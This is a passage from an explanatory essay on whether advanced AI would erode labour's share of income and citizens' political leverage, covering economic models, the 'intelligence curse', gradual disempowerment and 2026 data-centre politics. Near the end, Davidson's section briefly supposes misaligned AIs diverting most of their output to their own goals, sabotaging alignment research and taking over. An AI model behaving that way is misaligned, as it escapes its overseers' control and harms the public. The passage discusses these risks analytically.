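where K is the quantity of goods that machines provide, per person, and L is the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. Machines can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction, and people at most 1. Nobody in this economy needs human work to live well.

But K can grow without limit, while L stays at 1 because there is at most about one worker per person. The price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of it, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human-made ones.

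| K | Satisfaction from one more machine-made good | Satisfaction from one more human-intrinsic good | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

At K = 10, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them. These goods are therefore nearly free, and people spend almost all their money on one another's work.

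Human work is also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on it. Standard growth models usually leave out both effects because they tend to treat all goods as a single "output" and to have the rich spend their money in the same proportions as the poor.

Even a labour share of 99% would not give workers much bargaining power. If everybody stopped working at K = 10, total satisfaction would fall by only 6%, because the machines would still provide nearly 10 units. A general strike at K = 1, when workers received just 9% of income, would have reduced it by 9%.

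### Why labour's share might fall anyway

Trammell doubts that the real economy will behave like his example, because human work would not be the only thing in short supply. Natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested roads and patented products could also take a growing share of spending for the same reason. Neither these goods nor human performance dominates the economy now. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

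Some goods are also valuable only relative to what other people have. In a lawsuit or an arms race, both sides can double their spending without either gaining an advantage, but a side that stopped would fall behind. If the side with more weapons nearly always wins, an extra weapon might not lose value as weapons become plentiful, and military spending could take an ever larger share of income. If robots build the weapons, that income goes to the owners of capital.

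People may never tire of certain other things. Trammell's examples include extra years of life and philanthropy. Someone who wanted as many happy minds to exist as possible might pay to create artificial ones, and would always have a use for more capital. Even if there are few such people, they will save more than those who are content with what they have, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and decide how most of the money is spent.

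Time may be a bigger problem for workers than any of these. A concert takes an evening, and an evening can only be spent once. Trammell gives a second formula,

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Once N(1 − e^−K) is above 1, the best choice is to spend no time on human goods at all, even if they are free. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it cost nothing. The same applies to appetite, since every meal cooked by a person displaces one that might be healthier and taste better.

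He also expects AI to keep inventing new things to buy. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend everything on singers. Singers still receive a negligible share of income today, because people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, although the company could restrict its supply to whatever quantity was most profitable.

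This seems to be Trammell's strongest reason, because it explains why his example could mislead. The example holds the range of machine-made goods fixed, so people eventually have enough of them. In the past the range has grown, and AI that does research would presumably make it grow faster.

### The evidence that people want other people

Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, spending will move towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the human involved. Concert pianists are only a small part of it. A doctor could leave the diagnosis and the paperwork to AI and still have a job if patients would pay extra to hear the news from a person.

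He opens with the example of Starbucks. Machines that make coffee have existed for years, and the company tried to run its cafes with fewer workers. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

In another experiment, Imas and colleagues had people bid real money for art prints. Bids were higher when a print was one of a kind rather than one of many copies, by 44% if an artist had made it but only 21% if AI had. In other experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that some others would not be allowed to buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. Imas thinks the desire for things others can't have is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people, and so it should grow in importance as people get richer.

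The experiments show that people value human work differently, at least for art, but they are weaker evidence about nursing or teaching. The taste for exclusive things could also benefit the owners of beach houses and old paintings as much as it benefits workers.

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields such as education, care and hospitality. But many of these jobs exist today because no machine can do them, so the number does not measure how many customers would still want a person if a machine were just as good.

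He also points out that rich households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services than poor ones do. In research he cites, rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts between sectors, such as from farming to services, and changes in prices for only about a quarter.

In the comments on *What will be scarce?*, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent a larger share of their income than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Everyone has become vastly richer since then, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. He thinks comparing rich and poor people who can buy the same goods reveals little about a future with many new goods. This is a good reply to the claim that billionaires' current habits predict everyone's future habits. It is less convincing for care and teaching, which have grown into very large sectors.

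Imas claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will hold at its present level. Even a substantial share could be divided very unevenly among workers. In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo says the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian, because cultures differ in whom they admire. He thinks that even if everybody valued some art form without limit, it would support rising wages for only a few people.

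Customers also need to know that a person did the work. This is easy to tell with a cellist on stage and much harder with an illustrator or an online therapist. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) therefore treats reliable proof of human work as necessary for a well-paid market in it. The paper also points out that if labour's share of income falls, workers have less to spend on one another's services. The best customers are then likely to be rich people who live off capital, or institutions that need a human to be accountable. Workers would depend on the tastes of owners, or on laws that reserve certain jobs for people.

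### Does the share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), also from Economic Forces, Albrecht responds to Trammell and Patel and disputes the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he says it can approach 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, which would make labour worthless, or if capital grows without limit relative to labour.

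The first possibility is not quite as he describes it. In Restrepo's formula, a worker and 12 units of compute are perfect substitutes, and the worker still earns as much as the 12 units do. Labour's share falls to zero only if compute keeps growing, so the dispute is about whether capital can grow without limit.

Albrecht thinks it would be difficult for capital to take all of labour's share of income. People will go on adding capital only if the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He puts that reward at 3–5% a year. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better versions keep appearing. Capital would then have to keep earning at least 33% a year, however much capital already existed. If the return fell below that level, capital would stop growing and labour would keep some of its share.

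A return of 33% is very high by today's standards, but perhaps not for machines that build machines. A robot factory that could copy itself completely in less than three years, without human help, would achieve that return. Obsolescence may also be less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests. An old chip loses value because a new one does more for the same money, so the amount of compute can keep growing even when the total market value of the chips does not.

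Running out of land or energy looks like a more serious limit, but much of the income would then go to whoever owned them, which would not help workers.

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht defines the fate of the horse strictly. For demand for human labour to disappear, no dollar that anyone spends could pass through human hands at any point in the supply chain. He imagines AI taking over 85% of the economy completely, while human labour makes up at least 30% of the value of the rest. Labour's share would then be at least

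0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

This shows how extreme a share of exactly zero would be, though both numbers are assumptions. It is not very reassuring, because Trammell thinks a share below 5% would have much the same political consequences as zero.

Albrecht argues more convincingly that pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, as it did in the bread economy. He also notes that labour's share is 67% in the industries that use the most software and 55% in those that use the least, though that software, like earlier machines, still needed people to operate it.

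### Observations that would separate the two sides

One way to test the comparative advantage argument is to watch pay in a job after AI has learned to do it well. If Smith is right, AI will usually be more valuable in other uses, so replacing a worker will stay expensive and pay will hold up. If Restrepo is right, pay will follow the cost of the compute that could do the same work. AI and human costs were still close in mid-2026, when the best AI agent had a budget of $150 for freelance projects that had typically cost $200. If that budget falls to $5 for equally good work, Smith's argument will look much stronger if freelancers still earn $200 and much weaker if their pay falls towards $5.

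Imas told Patel that economists lack the data they need on human-intrinsic goods. He would ask people how much more they would pay for a service if a human still did one part of it and machines did the rest. Patel replied that nobody can survey demand for products that do not exist yet, and Trammell expects the money to go to such products.

Actual spending would therefore be better evidence than surveys. The most informative spending will be by customers who can easily afford either people or machines, on services in which machines match the best people, such as tutoring or therapy. Imas's view implies that these customers will keep spending a substantial part of their income on human tutors and therapists, even after years of new machine alternatives. Trammell's view implies that this share will shrink as the alternatives multiply, even if the customers still say they prefer people.

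## The case that owners and states would stop investing in people

Even if parents still want human teachers, most countries rely mainly on the government to pay them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think labour-replacing AI would remove much of the government's reason to fund education. Educated citizens earn more and pay more tax, but a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would gain little by educating anyone. They see the same problem wherever firms and states invest in people because they need workers. They don't think this is inevitable, and they propose ways to prevent it.

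### The argument in six premises

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, companies and other organisations with enough resources to shape the world. They think these actors look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the actors' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have given programmers free meals and done their laundry. Doing laundry brings in no money directly, but it may keep a programmer from leaving for a competitor.

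Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. (Economic) Firms and states invest in people largely because people's work brings in profits and taxes.
2. (Economic) AI will do most work more cheaply than people, so investing in people will bring in much less.
3. (Economic) Firms and states will be able to live on the income from AI instead.
4. (Political) Rulers also look after people because people can vote them out or overthrow them.
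5. (Political) AI will make it easier for rulers to resist such threats.
6. (Political) Laws, institutions and a sense of duty will not be strong enough to protect people once they bring in little money and pose little threat.

If all six are true, firms and states will invest much less in people.

The second premise is false if Noah Smith is right that people will keep well-paid work, and the fifth is false if elections continue to work as well as ever. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can be enough to keep a state investing in its people, as they were in Norway when it found oil, but they think few countries have institutions that good.

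They take the name from the "resource curse", the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, government or living standards. They expect the AI version to be stronger because AI would not run out as oil does, and it could eventually do the jobs an oil state still needs people for, such as pumping the oil, guarding it and running the ministries.

Drago and Laine also suggest treating a rise in corporate taxes' share of government revenue as a warning sign. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If the corporate tax share climbs towards the Saudi oil share, governments will have much less financial reason to care whether their people work. That would support the economic premises but provide little evidence about the political ones.

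### A school as an investment

Suppose schooling one child costs the state 100 and adds 500 to the child's lifetime earnings, which the state taxes at 30%. Automation then cuts the gain in earnings to 200.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in lifetime earnings | 500 | 200 |
| Extra tax at 30% | 150 | 60 |
| Gain or loss to the treasury | +50 | −40 |
| Gain to the child after tax | 350 | 140 |
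| Gain to the country as a whole | 400 | 100 |

After automation, schooling still makes the country richer, but a government that cared only about revenue would close the school, as it would whenever the gain in earnings fell below 333. A family could pay the cost of 100 itself and come out 40 ahead, so children from richer families might stay in school. Poorer children would drop out unless somebody lent them the money.

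Most governments also care about votes. Suppose closing the school would lose the government support that it values at 80. The school is then worth 60 in taxes and 80 in support, which is more than it costs, so it stays open. If the government became secure enough to value that support at only 20, the school would be worth 80 in total and would close. Working elections can therefore keep a school open after the taxes it brings in no longer cover its cost.

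Income from AI does not change the first column of the table. However rich a government is, it still gains 50 by spending 100 on the original school. But a government with plenty of AI revenue could survive without its people's taxes, so neglecting its people would no longer ruin it. It might also have more profitable uses for the money. If spending 100 on a data centre brought in 200, a government that could afford only one project would earn more from the data centre than from a school that brought in 150. Drago and Laine think competition between states would add to this pressure, because a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

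### Why firms might stop training people

Companies make a similar calculation when they hire graduates. A new recruit does simple work at first, and the company pays for the training partly because it will need managers later.

Drago and Laine imagine an AI system, released in 2030, that does every task 20% faster and 10% better than a company's junior employees. Using it to do one employee's work costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than employing that person. They expect most companies to respond by hiring fewer juniors, since that is easier than firing anyone. Later, a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to lay people off. As AI improves, the same thing happens to middle managers and then to senior ones. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". In the last stage, which they admit is their most speculative, some boards replace the chief executive too.

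They list several things that could slow it down, including regulation, unions, sceptical bosses and weak competition. Some industries also depend on prestige or personal relationships, which would protect their senior staff more than their juniors.

Companies could stop investing in young people well before AI can do senior jobs, if they expect it to be able to do them by the time today's recruits are ready for promotion. If they are wrong, they will run short of experienced staff, but a company that trains people while its rivals don't may lose those people to the rivals.

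### Votes, soldiers and revolts

AI does not obviously weaken the right to vote, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until neither voters nor politicians really made the decisions.

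Rulers who do not face real elections still need soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits how a government can treat its people. If it treats the part of the population it recruits from too badly, its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they begin.

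*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. A government could do this long before AI can do most jobs, so the political premises might come true before the economic ones.

Some oil-rich autocrats, as in Oman, have built welfare states because they feared revolt, while others, as in Equatorial Guinea, have left most people poor. Drago and Laine do not find cases like Oman reassuring, because a ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them once AI had removed the threat.

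*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state run for the owners of capital that can either share income with workers or repress them. Sharing gets more expensive as automation widens inequality, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital accumulates, the state eventually chooses repression, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is so weak that small concessions are enough. A stronger threat of revolt can therefore leave workers worse off in this model.

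### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine's argument relies on powerful people and organisations following their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it from them. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it happens as institutions stop needing people to take part.

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they distinguish two kinds of alignment. Explicit alignment comes from people's deliberate actions, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A state that wants a strong economy needs healthy, educated workers, so it has a reason to provide clinics and schools whether or not anyone votes for them. They suspect that implicit alignment is the more important kind, and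 that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

Competition then has the same effect as selfishness in the other argument. Imagine a company whose owner wants to keep her employees. If AI lets her rivals make better decisions faster and at a tenth of the cost, she must replace her staff or lose her customers. Either way, the companies that survive are the ones that employ fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure from military and economic rivals.

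A government can relieve the pressure on companies by applying the same rule to all of them, as governments have done with child labour, but there is no world government to do the same for rival states. The argument therefore seems stronger for countries with powerful enemies than for companies within one country, though companies that compete abroad would also be hard to protect.

At present the rules tend to favour AI. Employers must obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. Students also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, and firms have less reason to train them. This leaves fewer skilled people to hire, so firms automate sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

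The owners of AI may lose control too, keeping only formal power, if AI systems make investment and hiring decisions faster than anyone can check them. Drago and Laine, by contrast, expect human owners to take most of the gains, at least for a while.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have less and less say in government. The workers in the bread economy were in roughly this position after the self-running machines arrived. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities in a very rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A state might also come to treat its citizens as a security risk.

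Relative disempowerment would be dangerous even while incomes rose, since people with no influence could do little if their situation got worse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on redistribution alone. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and, for a similar reason, recommends passing it early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

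Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account makes matters worse. In that account, as people lose influence, it becomes easier to take more of it away, and hardly anyone organises to stop the process. He thinks history makes this implausible, because people react to new technology, form movements and sometimes change its course.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that the companies replacing workers would also gain the money to influence politics and culture. This explains how resistance could fail, but they do not estimate how strong it would be or when it would start. If it started while firms and armies still needed people, it might well succeed. Less reassuringly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

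### Elites who withdraw and people who stop learning

Carvalho describes an even worse outcome, in which most people become destitute or die. He calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

The first is that the rich might stop trading with everyone else. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and clothes and to hire cooks, cleaners and gardeners. It pays corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes on this activity. With advanced AI, the family could instead use the factory to make robots that do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would live as well as before, but there would be no sales or wages to tax. If many families did this, GDP would fall even though the owners were no poorer.

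In Drago and Laine's account, the state collects plenty of tax from AI companies, but Carvalho thinks it may not have the money to help people even if it wants to. He also thinks the rich would feel less sympathy for people they never met. Medieval lords were not egalitarian, but they needed stewards, clerks, blacksmiths and peasants, and custom bound them to protect the people who worked for them.

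A completely self-sufficient household is implausible because it would need chips, medicines and minerals from all over the world, and almost no family could afford a factory that makes advanced chips. Carvalho's alternative, a small club of owners who trade only with one another, is more plausible. A government could also tax the land and the robots, which are hard to hide, though whether it would dare to is a political question.

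Carvalho's second mechanism is that people might become less skilled. His example is AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind. The first version performed about as well as the median contestant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of contestants. A student who reads about this has less reason to learn to code. If enough students give up, he suggests, the same system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Companies would then use it more, and even fewer students would learn to code.

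He gives three other ways in which skills could decline. People who leave one kind of task to AI may get worse at others that build on it. For example, an economist who never learned to write proofs may struggle to develop new theories. People also learn from classmates and colleagues, so when some give up on learning, the others may learn less too. In a neighbourhood where many adults have lost their jobs, children see fewer examples of the habits that work requires.

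In the school example, automation cut the gain from schooling from 500 to 200. If Carvalho is right, the gain could fall further because pupils would stop trying, and the government would have even less reason to pay. But he also cites evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and programming. AI tutors might also make skills much cheaper to learn. His closest precedent for a general collapse is the experience of indigenous societies under colonialism. Colonial governments took land and children by force, so this seems a poor guide to what people would do if a new technology only made their skills less valuable.

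Carvalho also points out that AI companies could gain bargaining power. If a country's businesses relied on a few foreign AI suppliers, those suppliers could threaten to cut them off, which would be like a general strike organised by the owners. The threat would be much weaker if anyone could run a good model cheaply, but Carvalho thinks elites could withdraw and skills could decline even then.

### Who would buy the goods?

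A common objection is that companies need customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get most of their money from work. If they lost that income to AI, the owners of AI would have nobody to sell to, so they would have a selfish reason to keep people's incomes up.

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) turns this objection into a model. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. For each good, one owner controls a modern method of mass production, which is profitable only if enough people buy the product. The method requires skilled staff until AI replaces them. Each owner saves money by replacing their staff, but when all the owners do so, the middle class disappears and nobody is left to buy the luxuries.

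A simple example with invented numbers shows how owners' interests differ. Each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. With AI in use, every person earns 10 from unskilled work. The state can tax profits to pay everyone a basic income. All figures are per person.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | Profit on the 5th good, after tax | Profit on the 12th good, after tax | Total profit, after tax |
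|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 5 |
| One third | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| One half | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.3 |

The maker of the twelfth good wants a tax of one third to fund a basic income, because otherwise nobody can afford that good, while the maker of the fifth wants no tax because people will buy it anyway. Owners as a group do best without the tax. When they pay 2 in tax, people spend 2 more on their products, but only half of that is profit, so the owners lose 1.

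In Saint-Paul's model, the outcome depends on which owners control policy. If a maker of luxuries sets policy, people get a basic income. If the state can't collect enough tax for that, that owner would rather restrict AI and keep the middle class in work. If policy goes to the highest bidder, the makers of necessities win and there is no redistribution. But they may oppose AI if they expect public pressure to force high taxes on them once it is in use. Makers of luxuries might instead win the bidding if owners value staying in business for its own sake.

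Even this model gives the objection limited support, and it leaves out the main reply, which is that owners and states could buy what they want from one another. Saint-Paul assumes that the owners are so few that their own spending hardly matters. Drago and Laine expect the economy to shift towards whatever owners and states want, such as data centres, weapons, land or a colony on Mars. The members of Carvalho's club of owners would also buy from one another.

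The reply seems right for the long run. A company wants customers because it can use their money to buy other things, and ultimately those things come from somebody's work or property. If machines can make everything the owners want, customers who have nothing to offer in return are no use to them. The owners of self-running bakeries would stop baking for people who couldn't pay and use the machines to make something else.

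The objection is stronger during the transition. Supermarkets, carmakers and phone companies have shops, factories and brands designed for ordinary buyers, and they could not quickly switch to selling to a few billionaires. These companies have political influence and would lose a great deal if wages collapsed. Drago and Laine themselves think companies might depend on ordinary consumers for a short time.

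### What AI companies need from the public in 2026

For now, AI companies need places to build data centres as well as customers, and in the United States local governments can often refuse permission. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November 2026 and favoured tighter controls in 46. A week after the midterm elections, Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one.

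Boise is not unusual. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before companies propose specific projects. The same group counted 75 projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. The EC&M article also describes a July order by New York's governor. Until July 2027, the largest AI data centres there can't get permits unless they pass an environmental and economic review.

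Politicians who support data centres also need voters to keep them in office. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reports that voters in a small Missouri town removed half the city council over a data centre. In Virginia, voters' support for data centres fell from 69% in 2023 to 35%.

Power supply and a shortage of workers are further constraints, and EC&M names them as the main obstacles to data centre construction. Data centres usually share the grid with homes and other businesses, and higher electricity bills are one of their opponents' main complaints. AI companies also still employ human researchers, though they will probably need electricians for longer. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, the companies may soon need far fewer human researchers.

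AI companies still need ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware cites the growing use of AI by working adults in America as one reason computing power is so scarce. Many of these people use AI to do their jobs, so some demand for AI still depends on human employment.

Most opponents of data centres complain about electricity, water, noise and land. They have influence because they live nearby and can vote, and they would keep it even if they lost their jobs. Their influence is evidence against the idea that people can bargain only with their work. Jedlička says this kind of resistance is missing from accounts of gradual disempowerment.

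Local opposition has limits, however. Many of the pauses are short. Memphis, for example, adopted a 135-day pause after an 18-month proposal failed on a tied vote. Companies can also build elsewhere. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that more than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused development since February, and quotes two state legislators who think the projects will go to Virginia or overseas. A national pause would be harder to avoid, but it could still send construction abroad.

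*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) links the enormous investment in chips and data centres to AI companies' growing interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

A town has the most influence before it grants a permit, because closing a finished data centre would be much harder than refusing a new one. According to EC&M, developers increasingly negotiate commitments on infrastructure and the environment before they build. These commitments may well improve life for the neighbours, but they do not give the public a share of the income from AI.

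## The case that governments would go on serving citizens who do not work

The residents who blocked data centres in 2026 used their votes, which people have whether or not they work. Some people who reject the second step of the argument think national elections could protect the public in the same way. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend this view at length. Their *Liberalism Forever* compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states.

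The comparison has an obvious weakness, because employers in Marx's time still needed workers. But Goldstein and Salib's main argument does not depend on the comparison. They take the standard reasons for favouring markets and democracy and ask whether each would still hold if AI did most of the work.

### Which reasons survive

They think almost all the reasons for relying on markets would still hold. Some of the information in an economy does not exist until people face real prices and choose, so a very capable AI planner would lack it even if it might be able to process everything else. A tenant, for example, may not know what she would give up for a larger flat until she has to decide. AI could also remove some causes of market failure by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts.

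None of this helps people without money, since businesses serve only customers who can pay. Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic governments to redistribute income, so their case depends mostly on their argument about democracy.

Selectorate theory explains a leader's spending by the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a government has 1,000 to spend in a country of 100 adults. It can buy public goods worth 30 to every adult, or it can divide the money among its supporters. A dictator who needs only ten supporters can give each of them 100, which they will prefer to the public goods. A democratic leader who needs 51 supporters can give each of them less than 20, so public goods are the better way to keep their support. In this example, public goods become the better choice once a leader needs more than about 33 supporters.

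This calculation doesn't depend on how much anybody produces, so Goldstein and Salib see no reason for AI to change it. But it assumes that the leader needs 51 supporters. If automated soldiers and police allowed a leader to ignore the election result, ten might be enough, so the theory is better at explaining why democracies serve their people than why they would remain democracies.

Goldstein and Salib also use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which, when a revolt looks likely, the rich promise to share their wealth. The poor do not believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible. If AI ended the danger of revolt, the rich would no longer have this reason to share power.

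Goldstein and Salib answer that technology might also give ordinary people more powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand redistribution too.

Neither answer is very reassuring. A government that feared its citizens' weapons would have a strong reason to watch them more closely, and AI systems might win their share of income at people's expense. A better answer is that people in democracies already have the vote. To take it away, elites would need broad consent or a coup, so losing interest in the public would not be enough.

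Elections might even become more useful for correcting mistakes. Voters can notice that their lives are getting worse and remove the government without understanding its policies. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more when change is fast and dictators might live for a very long time. They concede that voters' combined judgement will matter less once AI can make very accurate predictions.

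They also warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most compute could buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that simply do what a particular person wants, and perhaps capping the combined vote of any other AIs.

### Would a government funded by AI still need its public?

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues misapply the theory of rentier states when they worry that a government living on AI taxes would stop depending on its people. Rentier states live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, not on taxing their people's work. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose account Goldstein and Salib discuss, was describing governments that receive their income from abroad and need few people to collect it. A government that taxed AI would need the owners to pay their taxes and keep the machines running. If the owners refused, it would lose revenue, just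 as it does now when workers strike.

This shows that AI's owners would have bargaining power over the government. The public would share that power only if many people owned AI. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to lead to broad ownership, presumably because people would invest some of the money in shares.

Goldstein and Salib think that if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to seize the company or regulate it heavily, and share out the gains. In the bread economy, a tax of one half on the machine owners' 2,800 loaves would give each of the 100 workers 14 loaves, more than the 12 they earn, and the workers could easily outvote the owners. Goldstein and Salib accept that seizing the company would slow growth, but they think the arrangement would be stable as long as the most productive people were a small minority of voters.

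Recent American experience does not suggest that taxing companies is easy. UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026* puts corporate tax receipts at $381 billion, compared with more than $2.8 trillion from individual income taxes. Corporate receipts were about $70 billion lower than the year before, which the article links to tax cuts that Congress passed in 2025. They fell during an AI boom, in a country with free elections. But most voters have jobs and may not have cared very much, and they might care a great deal more if they depended on that revenue for their income.

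Owners could also resist by paying for lobbying and campaigns, or by threatening to move abroad. If hospitals and ministries ran on one company's AI, that company could threaten to switch it off, a threat Carvalho expects from foreign suppliers. Democracy, redistribution and broad ownership would support one another while all three lasted, but a government that gave way on one would find the other two harder to defend.

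### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts more of the pessimists' case. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that states will have less incentive to look after citizens whose labour is worth little. He thinks power could then pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials, even if none of them set out to seize it.

He is not convinced that this small group would lose power too, unless AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users do not want. If AIs own nothing, all income from capital goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition from cheap copies will push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving them nothing to save. A government could also tax their income at more than 50%.

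The leaders would also be well placed to protect themselves. Davidson thinks only dozens of people would control the leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and have good reason to make a deal. He guesses that, if people solve the alignment problem, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

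Davidson finds one other version fairly coherent, in which AIs don't seek power but still serve people badly, and competition forces everyone to use them. In his example, owners must deploy AIs that divert over 99% of their output to the AIs' own purposes. He doubts this could last, because people could set millions of AIs to work researching the problem. Those AIs would either make AI more trustworthy or sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, the real danger would be AI that seeks power.

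Overall, he thinks the convincing forms of gradual disempowerment are kinds of misalignment or concentrated human power. He worries more about AI takeovers and deliberate coups, partly because people would have time to respond to a gradual process.

The general public still loses in the version that Davidson accepts, and his point about coordination may imply a worse outcome for them. If a few dozen leaders could easily agree to protect themselves from AI, they could presumably also agree to stop sharing its income with everyone else.

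Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power need not bring real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in how to spend it, while his predecessors had a large say. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers by force rather than through gradual, unnoticed change, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and overthrew another. The history partly supports both commenters. Kings kept their titles after losing the power behind them, but they lost much of that power to opponents who could fight.

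Kulveit also argued that people who lived on investments would depend more on the state, which enforces property rights. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. Another defender of the disempowerment argument answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because a job currently protects people from some of what a bad government could do to them, and without jobs they would have to trust the government more.

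### The example of pensioners

Pensioners already have to trust the government in this way, and in rich countries it mostly pays them. OECD's *Old-age pensions* puts spending on the old and on survivors at 9.4% of GDP in the average member country in 2023, or about 21% of government spending. UA.News reports that the United States spent nearly $1.7 trillion on Social Security in fiscal year 2026 and nearly $1.1 trillion on Medicare, which mainly pays for older people's health care. Together, the two programs made up more than a third of federal spending, which Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ* puts at $7.4 trillion.

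Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country also makes large transfers to disabled and destitute people. They think nothing inherently prevents such transfers from continuing indefinitely. Today, a rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that other rich people's taxes help to fund. The others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. In principle, this system could continue when nobody works.

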